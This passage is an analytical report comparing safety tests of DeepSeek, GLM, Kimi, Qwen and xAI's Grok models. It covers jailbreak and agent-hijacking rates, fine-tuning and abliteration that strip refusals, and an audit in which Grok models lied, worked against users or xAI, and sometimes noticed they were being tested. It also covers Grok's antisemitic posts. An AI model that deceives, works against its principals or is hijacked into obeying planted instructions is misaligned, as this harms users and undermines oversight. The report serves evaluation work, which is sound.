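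No published test covers both R1 and V4 Pro and compares each with a leading model. CAISI's two rounds of testing come closest, but their methods differ too much to combine the results into a single trend. In 2025, CAISI reported the effect of a common jailbreak on several kinds of overtly malicious requests. In 2026, it chose the most effective jailbreak for each model, separated cyber requests from biological ones, and used its own new private test for hijacking.

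The missing comparison would be easier to make for DeepSeek than for most companies because its old weights are still public. A tester could run R1, R1-0528, V3.1, V3.2 and V4 Pro through one set of attacks in the same week. Testing the leaders' older models is harder because they are available only as long as their developers choose to offer them. CAISI is well placed to do this work, as it already has the 2025 test set and has run both V3.1 and V4 on its own servers.

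A repeat would need more than one jailbreak, though, because a good attack would still succeed close to 100% of the time against a DeepSeek model that had become moderately harder to break. The time or number of attempts an attacker needs would be more informative. FAR.AI's 15 minutes for V4 Pro is one such measurement, and a later model that took a skilled attacker two days to break would be a real advance even if the attacker eventually succeeded.

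The October 2026 results from Fangcun AI and MLCommons are more encouraging than FAR.AI's. They don't overturn FAR.AI's findings, because Fangcun suspects that the model recognised its tests and MLCommons used different attacks, but they suggest that DeepSeek's models now handle more of what standard tests contain. In the published tests, the attacks that still work are those somebody chose because they work on DeepSeek, and a determined attacker would use the same ones.

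## Other Chinese open-weight developers: GLM, Kimi and Qwen

Three other Chinese companies compete closely with DeepSeek in open-weight models: Z.ai with GLM, Moonshot AI with Kimi and Alibaba with Qwen. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, an opinion piece in favour of restrictions, calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak", which is mostly true of help with hacking but less true of jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 worked on hacking tasks that some American models refuse. Some GLM and Kimi models resist standard jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's do, and Moonshot improved a great deal between two releases.

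### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and the company released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In an assessment finished on 8 July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In the safety tests, CAISI compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

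GLM-5.2's willingness to help with hacking depended on the wording of the request. It refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, even under the most effective public jailbreak. CAISI then set it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark by Carnegie Mellon researchers in which an AI agent must turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, the agent completed before the model refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused on any of the tasks. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive hacking when nothing in the request sounds malicious.

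A model's willingness to write exploits isn't necessarily a defect, because security researchers also write them, often to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix. A model that declines is less useful to them, which Anthropic seems to accept. The safety non-profit SaferAI found, according to The Next Web, that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers couldn't finish their cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. At least part of this gap therefore comes from different policies on work that helps both attackers and defenders.

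GLM-5.2's good score on openly malicious requests is also open to some doubt. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at GuidePoint Security described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to jailbreak the model. CAISI tried a fixed set of public jailbreaks on single messages, but people on a forum can refine and share their attacks.

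On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones. Its answers were also more detailed than the American models'. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the test doesn't show how much the answers would help someone trying to cause harm.

CAISI was most positive about GLM-5.2's resistance to agent hijacking. The public attacks that the model withstood covered four attacker goals, each delivered by email, calendar event and document. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models against CAISI's automated search for new attacks, but that search covered only one goal and one delivery route, with five runs, and CAISI called the model only "probably" more robust. Resistance to known attacks also falls far short of security. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming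 Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model.

A rival developer's tests support CAISI's ranking. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, reports tests of four models on the same 254 malicious agent tasks. GLM-5.2 fully refused 62.2% of them, Kimi K3 57.5%, DeepSeek's V4-Flash 49.6% and K2-Horizon 46.9%. The developer's own model came last, so it is unlikely to have tilted the test in its favour. The 12.6-point gap between GLM-5.2 and V4-Flash is probably real, but GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 differ by only 12 tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused one of 57 harmless tasks, and the other models refused none.

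GLM-5.2 refused outright in only 22.5% of the 40 tasks where an attacker had planted instructions. That figure excludes any tasks where the agent ignored the planted instruction and carried on with its job, which may be why it looks poor next to GLM-5.2's results in CAISI's hijacking test.

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a skill Z.ai had specifically trained. Z.ai said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls, and it set up a programme to give selected security partners access. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning that open-weight models this good at hacking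 would probably make cyber threats grow much faster. The delay shows that Z.ai took the risk seriously, but only a repeat of CAISI's tests would show whether GLM-5.3 refuses more than GLM-5.2 did.

### Kimi from K2 to K3

CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, but only for capability and for agreement with Chinese government narratives. It found about 26% agreement in Chinese and 7% in English. The best evidence on Moonshot's safeguards comes from a Beijing institute's study, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *ForesightSafety Bench* tested several generations of models on the same prompts, first directly and then with five kinds of jailbreak. One set of prompts covers general harms such as crime, hate and breaches of privacy, and another covers dangerous science. The table gives the percentage of attempts that obtained harmful content.

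| Model | General harms, direct | General harms, jailbreak | Science, direct | Science, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.33 | 18.00 | 24.27 | 37.19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 26.69 | 6.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.67 | 4.67 | 24.37 | 20.94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 8.80 | 23.87 | 15.64 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.33 | 11.07 | 29.2 | 6.44 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.33 | 9.60 | 23.94 | 21.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 24.77 | 1.64 |

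Kimi's failure rate under jailbreaks on general harms fell from 18% for K2 to 0.73% for K2.5. The percentages imply about 1,500 attempts per model, or roughly 270 failures for K2 and 11 for K2.5, far too big a difference to be chance. K2 failed almost twice as often as DeepSeek V3.2, while K2.5 failed about a thirteenth as often as the DeepSeek model. Kimi's gap with Claude Haiku 4.5 shrank from about 18 percentage points to less than one. K2.5 also failed less often than an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which failed 1.93% of the time. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 failed 2.40% of the time, also much less often than DeepSeek.

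The science results suggest narrower progress. Kimi's failure rate under jailbreaks fell steeply there too, but its rate on direct questions rose slightly, and K2.5 gave harmful answers about four times as often without a jailbreak as with one. It may have learned to recognise jailbreaks, which doesn't help with direct questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same pattern, so this isn't unique to Moonshot. Tong and colleagues infer that ordinary scientific questions can get past safeguards by accident. The grader may also have marked some acceptable answers as harmful, since every model, including Claude, failed on more than half of the direct pharmacy questions.

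*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* found that the next version, K2.6, also gave fewer unsafe answers under jailbreak attack than without it. It lists possible explanations including genuine robustness, grading errors and refusals triggered by a jailbreak's style rather than its content. The benchmark covered only open-weight models, and the larger Chinese and American ones were close together in how much attacks changed their results. Google's Gemma 4 31B also did better under attack, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did only 3.3 points worse.

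K2.5 didn't improve on K2 in every test. When Tong and colleagues gave models dangerous instructions for a robot, K2 carried out 51.8% of them and K2.5 57.5%. The ranking was unusual, with Claude Haiku 4.5 worst at 69.4% and GPT-5.2 best at 9.0%.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploit development or offensive hacking. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

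K3 could therefore do more damage than GLM-5.2, and neither model declined this kind of work. The agencies ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they switched off the American models' outer filters to measure full ability. Their assessment doesn't measure a safety gap or show whether K3 refuses openly malicious requests more often than K2.6 did. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

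### Qwen's mixed record

In the same study, jailbreak success against Alibaba's models rose from 4.67% for Qwen2.5-72B to 11.07% for Qwen3-Max on general harms, but fell from 20.94% to 6.44% on dangerous science. Qwen fell further behind Claude on general harms and moved closer to it on dangerous science. The study's three Qwen models also differ in size, so the changes may not come from safety training alone.

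Safety has been no steadier across smaller Qwen models. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested them on a public list of harmful requests without any jailbreak attack. The original Qwen-7B-Chat gave safe answers to all of the requests, Qwen2.5-7B to 94.8%, and Qwen3-8B to 99.0%, or 97.3% with its reasoning mode on. Alibaba's own Qwen3Guard graded the answers. It rated 94.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers safe, while the study counted 96.5% of them as refusals, so differences of one or two percentage points don't mean much.

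Qwen3.5 has done much better in a test by other researchers. *aiXamine* (2026) scores resistance to jailbreaks out of 100, with higher scores safer, and four Qwen3.5 models scored between 98.7 and 99.5. Claude-4.5 scored 98.5, GPT-5 90.2 and DeepSeek's much older R1 51.8. On an attack that adapts to the model, the Qwen3.5 models scored 98 or 99 and GPT-5 scored 75. This is the best result for any of the three developers, and on that test the gap with the American leaders had disappeared. These scores can't be compared with Qwen3-Max's 11.07% to measure progress, because the two studies used different attacks. On identical prompts, the clearest gain for Alibaba's larger models is on science, while the image-and-text models in *Same Model, Different Weakness* improved by only about five points.

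### What published weights do to a safety score

CAISI described its GLM-5.2 figures as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested misuse through prompts alone. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can also get around its safeguards by other means, such as abliteration, which alters the model so that it stops refusing.

Closed models have had a similar weakness. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples, without releasing the weights. For *Illusory Safety*, a FAR.AI study from February 2025, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 on harmful material. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards they rarely refused,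 and all four scored above 80%. An attacker who could fine-tune these models would have found little difference between DeepSeek's and those of the leading American developers.

Murphy and colleagues noted that a simple filter on the models' answers would have protected the closed models against their attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made filtering routine, and CAISI's 2026 safety tests of Opus and GPT-5.5 included the two companies' subject-specific classifiers. These filters protect the standard service, but CAISI attacked the closed models only through prompts, so its tests don't show whether a fine-tuned copy of one would still refuse harmful requests today.

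The value of a better refusal score for an open-weight model depends on who runs the model. People who use Z.ai's own service get the model's refusals plus any filters Z.ai adds. A company that runs the unmodified weights for its staff gets the refusals, which will stop an employee who asks for a phishing email on impulse. Someone who downloads the weights to misuse them can remove the refusals, so Kimi's improvement from 18% to 0.73% makes very little difference to that person. For the same reason, there is almost no gap between GLM and DeepSeek for that person, but a wide gap remains between either of them and a well-guarded closed model, however well Z.ai or DeepSeek trains its next release.

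People running a model may want to remove its refusals, but they have no reason to remove its protection against agent hijacking, because they are the victims. If GLM-5.2 is harder to hijack than DeepSeek V4, a company that runs it on its own servers keeps that benefit. Progress on hijacking is therefore worth more in an open-weight model than the same progress on refusals.

A single score for an open-weight model hides differences between the ways it is deployed. In a one-person audit of Kimi K3, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's own service, with its filter and reasoning on, and the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter and reasoning off. The results differed materially, and he concluded that single figures are too unstable to base policy on. Because several settings changed at once, the audit can't show how much of the difference came from the filter. A fair account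 of the gap would report separate scores for the service and the weights, along with how capable the model is once its refusals are removed.

That measure matters most for deliberate misuse, and the lag in capability is getting shorter. UK AISI measured a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on narrow cyber tasks, shorter than the lag it had found for open-weight models in 2025. On those tasks, a closed developer's safeguards would keep a given level of hacking ability from a determined attacker for about four months, until the attacker could download a model with similar ability.

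## xAI's Grok language models since Grok 4

xAI offers its recent Grok models through apps and an API without publishing their weights, so, unlike the open-weight developers, it can tighten their safeguards at any time. Most of the figures on how Grok's safeguards have changed come from xAI's own model cards, the documents in which developers report a new model's tests and safeguards (some companies call them system cards). According to these cards, Grok refuses nearly all harmful requests in ordinary chat. As an agent it did much worse in April 2026 than in late 2025, and the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 left the agent tests out.

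### Late cards and corrected figures

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, in the same week that Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and published no card with it. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, called such reports an industry standard and noted Musk's long-standing warnings about the dangers of AI. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. In it xAI admitted that earlier generations of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes and easy to hijack, and claimed that its new measures removed most of the risk.

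For those six weeks, the only public evidence of how Grok 4 handled harmful requests came from outside xAI, and some of it was weak. The OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident database, describes a jailbreak that produced instructions for illegal activities but gives no success rate.

xAI's later model cards came out sooner after release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November 2025 and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026, both after the models were publicly available. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gave 9 July 2026 as the public release date of Grok 4.5, and Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) confirmed the roll-out that day. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), issued under xAI's newer trading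 name, is dated 14 July, five days later. Grok 4.6 and its card both came out on 12 August, the launch date given in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The delay between a model's release and its card fell from 42 days for Grok 4 to none for Grok 4.6. Criticism may have helped, but disclosure laws were also taking effect over the same period.

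Launch dates are becoming less clear, which makes it harder to say when a model card is late. Grok 4.5 went through a beta test before its public release. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk said on 10 November 2026 that Grok 4.8 was still in training and that he planned a "soft rollout" to some users that week. He claimed that its evaluation results were improving but gave no scores.

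xAI's prompt figures have also needed correcting. Five days after publishing SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI corrected its results on four tests, including its hacking benchmark and its self-harm test. Anyone who quoted the first version in the week of the launch may have quoted wrong numbers.

### Chat refusals and agent tests

The cards from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 share several tests. To test refusals, xAI wrote requests for help with serious crimes, translated them into five other languages for a total of several thousand, and used another model to judge whether Grok answered. xAI then added jailbreaks to the user's message. AgentHarm, a public benchmark, tests whether an agent with tools will carry out openly malicious tasks such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. xAI's AgentHarm figures come from runs without jailbreaks, so they measure how often Grok complies with plain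 criminal requests. AgentDojo, which CAISI also used, tests whether an agent can be hijacked.

The table gives failure rates as percentages, so lower is safer. xAI tested some models both with and without a reasoning stage.

| Model and date on card | Harmful chat requests | With user jailbreaks | AgentHarm | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, API version (August 2025) | 0, English only | 0 | 14 | 2 |
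| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | 0, English only | 0 | 17.0 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning (September 2025) | 0, English only | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning (September 2025) | 0, English only | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning (November 2025) | 7 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning (November 2025) | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Grok 4.20, single agent (April 2026) | 0 | 1 | 30 | 33 |

The rise in the first column in November 2025, which makes Grok appear to get worse and then recover, came at least partly from a corrected mistake. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that a settings error had limited its earlier tests to the English prompts, although it had described them as covering six languages. The zeros for Grok 4 and its smaller related models therefore apply only to English. xAI warned that the new multilingual figures are not directly comparable with the old ones.

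The correction also shows how much an English-only test can miss. If xAI spread its prompts evenly over the six languages and Grok 4.1 answered none of the English ones, it answered about 8.4% of the non-English ones. Grok 4 may have had the same weakness, but its model card doesn't give enough information to tell.

The drop from 7% for Grok 4.1 to zero for Grok 4.20 is more believable, because xAI used the same test for both models and described it as multilingual each time. But a model that refuses every request in its developer's test may still answer differently worded ones, particularly if the developer has trained it on similar requests.

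Grok 4.1 answered 7% of plain harmful requests but only 2% of jailbroken ones. xAI said the jailbreak test checks whether an attack makes Grok answer requests it would previously have refused. If xAI left out the requests that Grok already answered, the 2% would be on top of the 7%. If it included them, Grok 4.1 resembled the Kimi models that refused more often when a prompt looked like a jailbreak.

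The agent results are the most worrying in the model cards. Grok 4.20's AgentHarm rate was twice that of Grok 4 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. On AgentDojo, 33% of planted attacks succeeded, up from 5% or less. The tests differ, but that is much closer to the 37% CAISI found for DeepSeek's R1 in one hijacking scenario than to the 4% it found for American models.

xAI hardly discussed the change. It wrote that Grok 4.20 "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm and that safety training was able to "greatly improve" robustness to attacks, repeating sentences from the Grok 4.1 card almost word for word. It also concluded that, with its safeguards, Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier generations. That is hard to square with a hijacking rate at least six times as high, especially as xAI was promoting a version of the model made up of several cooperating agents.

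An earlier Grok model had the same problem as Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a 26.9% hijacking rate for a model built to read and edit software projects, where planted instructions are a danger. Less than a month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported 0% with reasoning and 3% without. xAI can evidently build a Grok model that resists AgentDojo's attacks, but it hasn't done so consistently.

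### An audit of three Grok models

The Grok 4.20 card also includes an automated audit of Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, which allows the cleanest comparison between Grok releases. xAI ran the audit with its own tool, built on Anthropic's auditing program Petri 2.0. The tool expands human-written scenarios into detailed situations, each of which pushes the model towards a particular kind of bad behaviour. xAI reports how often that behaviour appears as a percentage of the relevant scenarios.

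| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with misuse in chat | 19 | 33 | 14 |
| Cooperates with misuse as an agent | 16 | 24 | 18 |
| Cooperates with misuse under a hostile system prompt | 16 | 20 | 32 |
| Confirms a user's delusions | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Works against the user | 23 | 22 | 14 |
| Works against xAI | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Mentions that it may be in a test | 10 | 8 | 9 |

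xAI reported in Grok 4.1's card that the model "refuses almost all harmful requests" in chat, but in the audit it cooperated with misuse in a third of the chat scenarios. Grok 4's rate was 19% in the audit, compared with zero on the English refusal list. The refusal list contains only single requests, and a single blunt request is easier to recognise than a situation that an automated auditor builds up to get a bad response.

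Grok 4.20 improved on both earlier models in chat but was slightly worse than Grok 4 as an agent. It was twice as likely as Grok 4 to cooperate when the system prompt encouraged misuse. The system prompt usually comes from the business building a product on the model, so this result is relevant to people who buy access to Grok to run a scam service. xAI described the increase as a side effect of training Grok 4.20 to follow system prompts more closely.

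The same training may have made Grok more honest. On a test that pressures the model to state something it doesn't believe, Grok 4 lied 43% of the time and Grok 4.20 lied 27% of the time, and xAI suggested better instruction-following as a possible reason. If so, the training that reduced lying also made Grok easier to misuse. It may also help explain the AgentDojo result, since a hijacked agent follows instructions from the wrong source, but this is a guess because xAI didn't offer a cause for that result.

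xAI wrote the audit's scenarios itself. It didn't report how many there were, so small differences such as 16% against 18% may be chance. The models mentioned the possibility of a test in about a tenth of cases, and xAI acknowledged that a model might suspect a test without mentioning it. The audit covers only Grok models, so it tracks xAI's progress but doesn't measure the gap between xAI and other developers.

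### From rules in the prompt to refusal training

xAI has changed how it teaches Grok to refuse. For Grok 4 it relied heavily on the system prompt. It wrote a basic refusal policy that told Grok to decline requests showing clear intent to cause serious harm, and a separate warning about jailbreaks. xAI reported that Grok 4 reasoned explicitly about the policy and refused far more harmful requests when the prompt included it. Filters in front of the model blocked some requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

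A developer can change rules in the prompt within hours without retraining the model, and outsiders can inspect the ones that xAI publishes for its consumer products. But the protection depends on the prompt. The Grok 4 card gives no failure rates for the model without its policy. SplxAI, a security company, tested Grok 4 with no system prompt and found that it leaked restricted data and obeyed hostile instructions in over 99% of prompt injection attempts. On SplxAI's safety score, where higher is better, Grok 4 got 0.42% and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 18.04%.

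SplxAI sells services in this field, and GPT-4o also scored poorly. The comparison doesn't describe Grok in xAI's own app, where it runs with xAI's prompt. It suggests that very little of Grok 4's good behaviour came from training, since the model showed almost none without instructions, while GPT-4o kept some of its safeguards under the same conditions.

xAI moved refusals into training within weeks of publishing the Grok 4 card. It trained Grok Code Fast 1 on examples of correct refusals and taught it to rank instructions, with the safety policy above the rest of the system prompt and the system prompt above the user. It kept a short fixed reminder at the start of every prompt, because the reminder made the model less likely to invent policies that didn't exist and reduced the amount of training needed. Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 also learned from examples of refusals.

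For Grok 4.20, xAI cited two published OpenAI methods. In the first, deliberative alignment, a model learns the safety policy itself and practises reasoning about it before answering. xAI fine-tuned Grok 4.20 on this kind of reasoning about its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests to sharpen the boundary between them. In certain domains, it also used techniques similar to OpenAI's "safe completions", which judge whether an answer's content is safe instead of training the model to either comply or refuse. A model trained this way can give general information on a sensitive question while leaving out dangerous detail.

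OpenAI published its paper on deliberative alignment in December 2024 and its paper on safe completions in August 2025. xAI cited both in April 2026, 16 and eight months later, though it may have started using the ideas earlier. A lagging developer can easily copy safety methods that leaders publish, as xAI did here. Refusals in chat improved, but resistance to hijacking fell in the same release, so the borrowed methods either didn't cover that weakness or couldn't offset some other change.

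xAI's filters are a separate layer, and it has published few numbers on them. In the Grok 4.1 card, it reported that its new filter missed 3% of requests for restricted biological knowledge and none for restricted chemical knowledge. When the requests included a prompt injection, it missed 20% and 12%. The Grok 4.20 card repeats the claim that the filter stops almost all direct requests but gives no new figures. In the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, xAI described a layered system of training, system prompts and filters, with the filters running on only some of the services that offer the model.

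### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

Grok 4.5 was the first model xAI trained with Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, and xAI redesigned its model cards at the same time. The next table shows failure rates from the Grok 4.6 card, which gives most results for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. The weapons and biology rows are 100 minus the refusal rates xAI reported.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
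| StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long conversations and tasks with jailbreaks | not given | 1.0% |
| General harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Biological weapons requests | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Chemical weapons requests | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Radiological and nuclear requests | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Child sexual abuse material | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Highest-risk dual-use biology questions | 16.7% | 9.3% |

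The most impressive change is the fall in standard jailbreaks from 0.73% to 0.04%, but the two figures may not come from the same test. The Grok 4.5 card reports 0.73% for all of xAI's jailbreaks, including those that take several messages. The Grok 4.6 card lists the same 0.73% as Grok 4.5's score on "standard" jailbreaks and puts attacks over several messages in a separate row, with no Grok 4.5 figure. xAI also updates its collection of jailbreaks continuously. If xAI carried the old number over, part of the fall comes from moving harder attacks into another row.

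Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests. It complied 2.6 times as often, although still less than 4% of the time. The result didn't change on the radiological and nuclear test, the only one in the table that xAI credits to an outside company, Scale AI. xAI's largest reported gains on weapons and jailbreaks are all on prompt sets that it assembled itself and could train against. xAI doesn't give the number of prompts in these tests, so readers can't tell whether changes of one or two points are more than noise.

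Grok 4.6's higher refusal rate on dual-use biology questions should reflect a change in the model itself, because xAI says it ran the tests in that part of the card without its production safeguards unless it states otherwise. These questions are not malicious but could help somebody working on a biological weapon. Grok 4.6 still answered about one in eleven of them.

Most comparisons between these model cards and the earlier ones are unreliable because xAI changed its tests. Grok 4.20 answered none of xAI's harmful chat requests and Grok 4.5 answered 1.1%, but the newer list includes requests whose harmful intent is well hidden. The dishonesty rate fell from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but xAI had changed the grading so that a model obviously playing a role no longer counts as lying. The two newer models can be compared on the new test, where dishonesty rose from 0.67% to 1.90%.

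Both cards omit AgentHarm, AgentDojo and the automated audit, the tests on which Grok 4.20 did badly. These tests matter more for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, which xAI sells mainly as agents for coding and office work. Grok 4.6's long jailbreak tests include extended malicious tasks, but neither card reports how often instructions planted in a document or code repository can hijack the model, so readers can't tell whether the 33% hijacking rate of April 2026 has gone down. xAI may have had a reason to drop the tests, such as replacing them with harder ones of its own, but it didn't give one.

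xAI first offered Grok 4.5 and 4.6 through its API, its coding agent, Cursor and add-ins for Microsoft Office, and planned to bring them to the Grok app and X later. Their low failure rates on self-harm and child safety at launch therefore didn't reflect what a teenager would have encountered in the Grok app that day.

### HackerBench

HackerBench is xAI's own test of hacking requests. It is the only safeguard test in the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards that compares Grok with competitors. It combines technical challenges with requests that xAI thinks a model should refuse and harmless tasks it should complete. xAI tested each model with its developer's usual safeguards. In the Grok 4.6 card, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests it should have refused, Grok 4.5 with 7.8%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with 22.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 25.0% and 35.7%.

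xAI leads on those numbers, and OpenAI's newest model in the comparison is 28.8 points behind. Grok completed all of the harmless tasks, so it didn't get this result by refusing everything. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all of them, while GPT-5.5 refused 1.1%.

The ranking depends on which requests belong on the forbidden list. In the first version of the Grok 4.5 card, xAI labelled the result "harmful compliance". Six days later, without changing the figures, SpaceXAI relabelled it "harmful/dual-use compliance" and explained that the list also includes borderline and dual-use requests. OpenAI and Anthropic may allow some dual-use requests that xAI forbids. If so, part of the 28.8-point gap would reflect differences in policy. Separate rates for plainly malicious and dual-use requests would settle this, but xAI published only the combined rate.

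Another benchmark in the same card, CyberGym, shows how easily the ranking could change. It tests whether an agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The first version of the card gave Opus 4.8 a zero because Anthropic's models had refused to reproduce any. xAI later replaced the zero with the 78.1% that Anthropic had measured with its safeguards off. Although Opus 4.8 refused every CyberGym task, it complied with more than a fifth of the forbidden requests on HackerBench.

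Grok 4.6's 0.9-point lead over Grok 4.5 on HackerBench is too small to mean much. xAI gave Grok 4.5 a CyberGym score of 80.4% in one card and 79.0% in the next, so its results for a single model can shift by more than that. The HackerBench figures are also among those that xAI corrected after publication. They still support the claim that Grok refuses most hacking requests when nobody is trying to trick it.

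### What outside testers found

On FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, Grok 4.5 was easy to break, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the worst model on HackerBench, resisted attacks. That same month, xAI reported that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of forbidden requests under attack.

Both results can be accurate. xAI reported an average over a large collection of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. If one of 137 jailbreaks always worked and the rest never did, the average success rate would be 0.73%, and an attacker who found that one could use it every time. Even if every attempt had the same independent 0.73% chance, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 95 attempts. FAR.AI measured how hard it is to find a jailbreak that works reliably, which is a better guide to what a determined criminal could do. xAI's figure is closer to what happens when people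 paste in jailbreaks they have found online.

Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 on its cloud, found it less aligned than the other developers' models it hosts. Microsoft earns money when customers choose Grok, so it had little commercial reason to judge it harshly, although it also has a long partnership with OpenAI.

Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates media for children, tested Grok as a consumer product and reported in January that it didn't direct users to help or to a trusted adult unless they mentioned self-harm in the most explicit terms. In xAI's later self-harm test, a model fails if it refuses without directing the user to help, or if it misses an implied crisis, and Grok 4.5 failed 0.50% of the time. That would be a large improvement if it carried over to the Grok app. But the January finding concerned an older model, and only a repeat of the Common Sense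 Media assessment on a newer Grok could confirm the improvement.

xAI has let other organisations test its models before release. For Grok 4.20 it gave outside evaluators an early version so that they could probe its refusals and look for deception and scheming, but the card doesn't name them or report their findings. For Grok 4.6 it wrote that outside evaluators had corroborated its results on cyber capabilities. That concerns how well the model can hack, and says nothing about whether it will refuse. Publishing the evaluators' reports on Grok's refusals would do more for xAI's credibility than another internal benchmark.

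According to *Илон Маск подключил к Grok Bot чужие модели* (2026), a Russian news report from October, Musk announced that xAI's Grok Bot would automatically send some text requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Users can't choose the model, but xAI's usage records will show which one answered. A tester who sends harmful requests to Grok Bot could therefore unintentionally measure Anthropic's safeguards, and the bot's compliance rate might fall even if xAI hadn't changed Grok. To test Grok itself, testers will need to check the usage records or call a named Grok model through the API.

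## Grok's public failures and the fixes that followed

xAI's model cards record how Grok answers prompts that xAI selected. Grok has also failed in public, and twice the reaction was strong enough to make xAI change something within days. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, the social network that xAI owned. Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok's image tools to undress real women in photographs and, according to researchers, children as well.

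### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Grok has an account on X that replies when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 its replies began praising Hitler and making insinuations about people with Jewish surnames, and in some Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the account's replies that afternoon and started deleting posts. On 12 July it apologised and explained what had happened.

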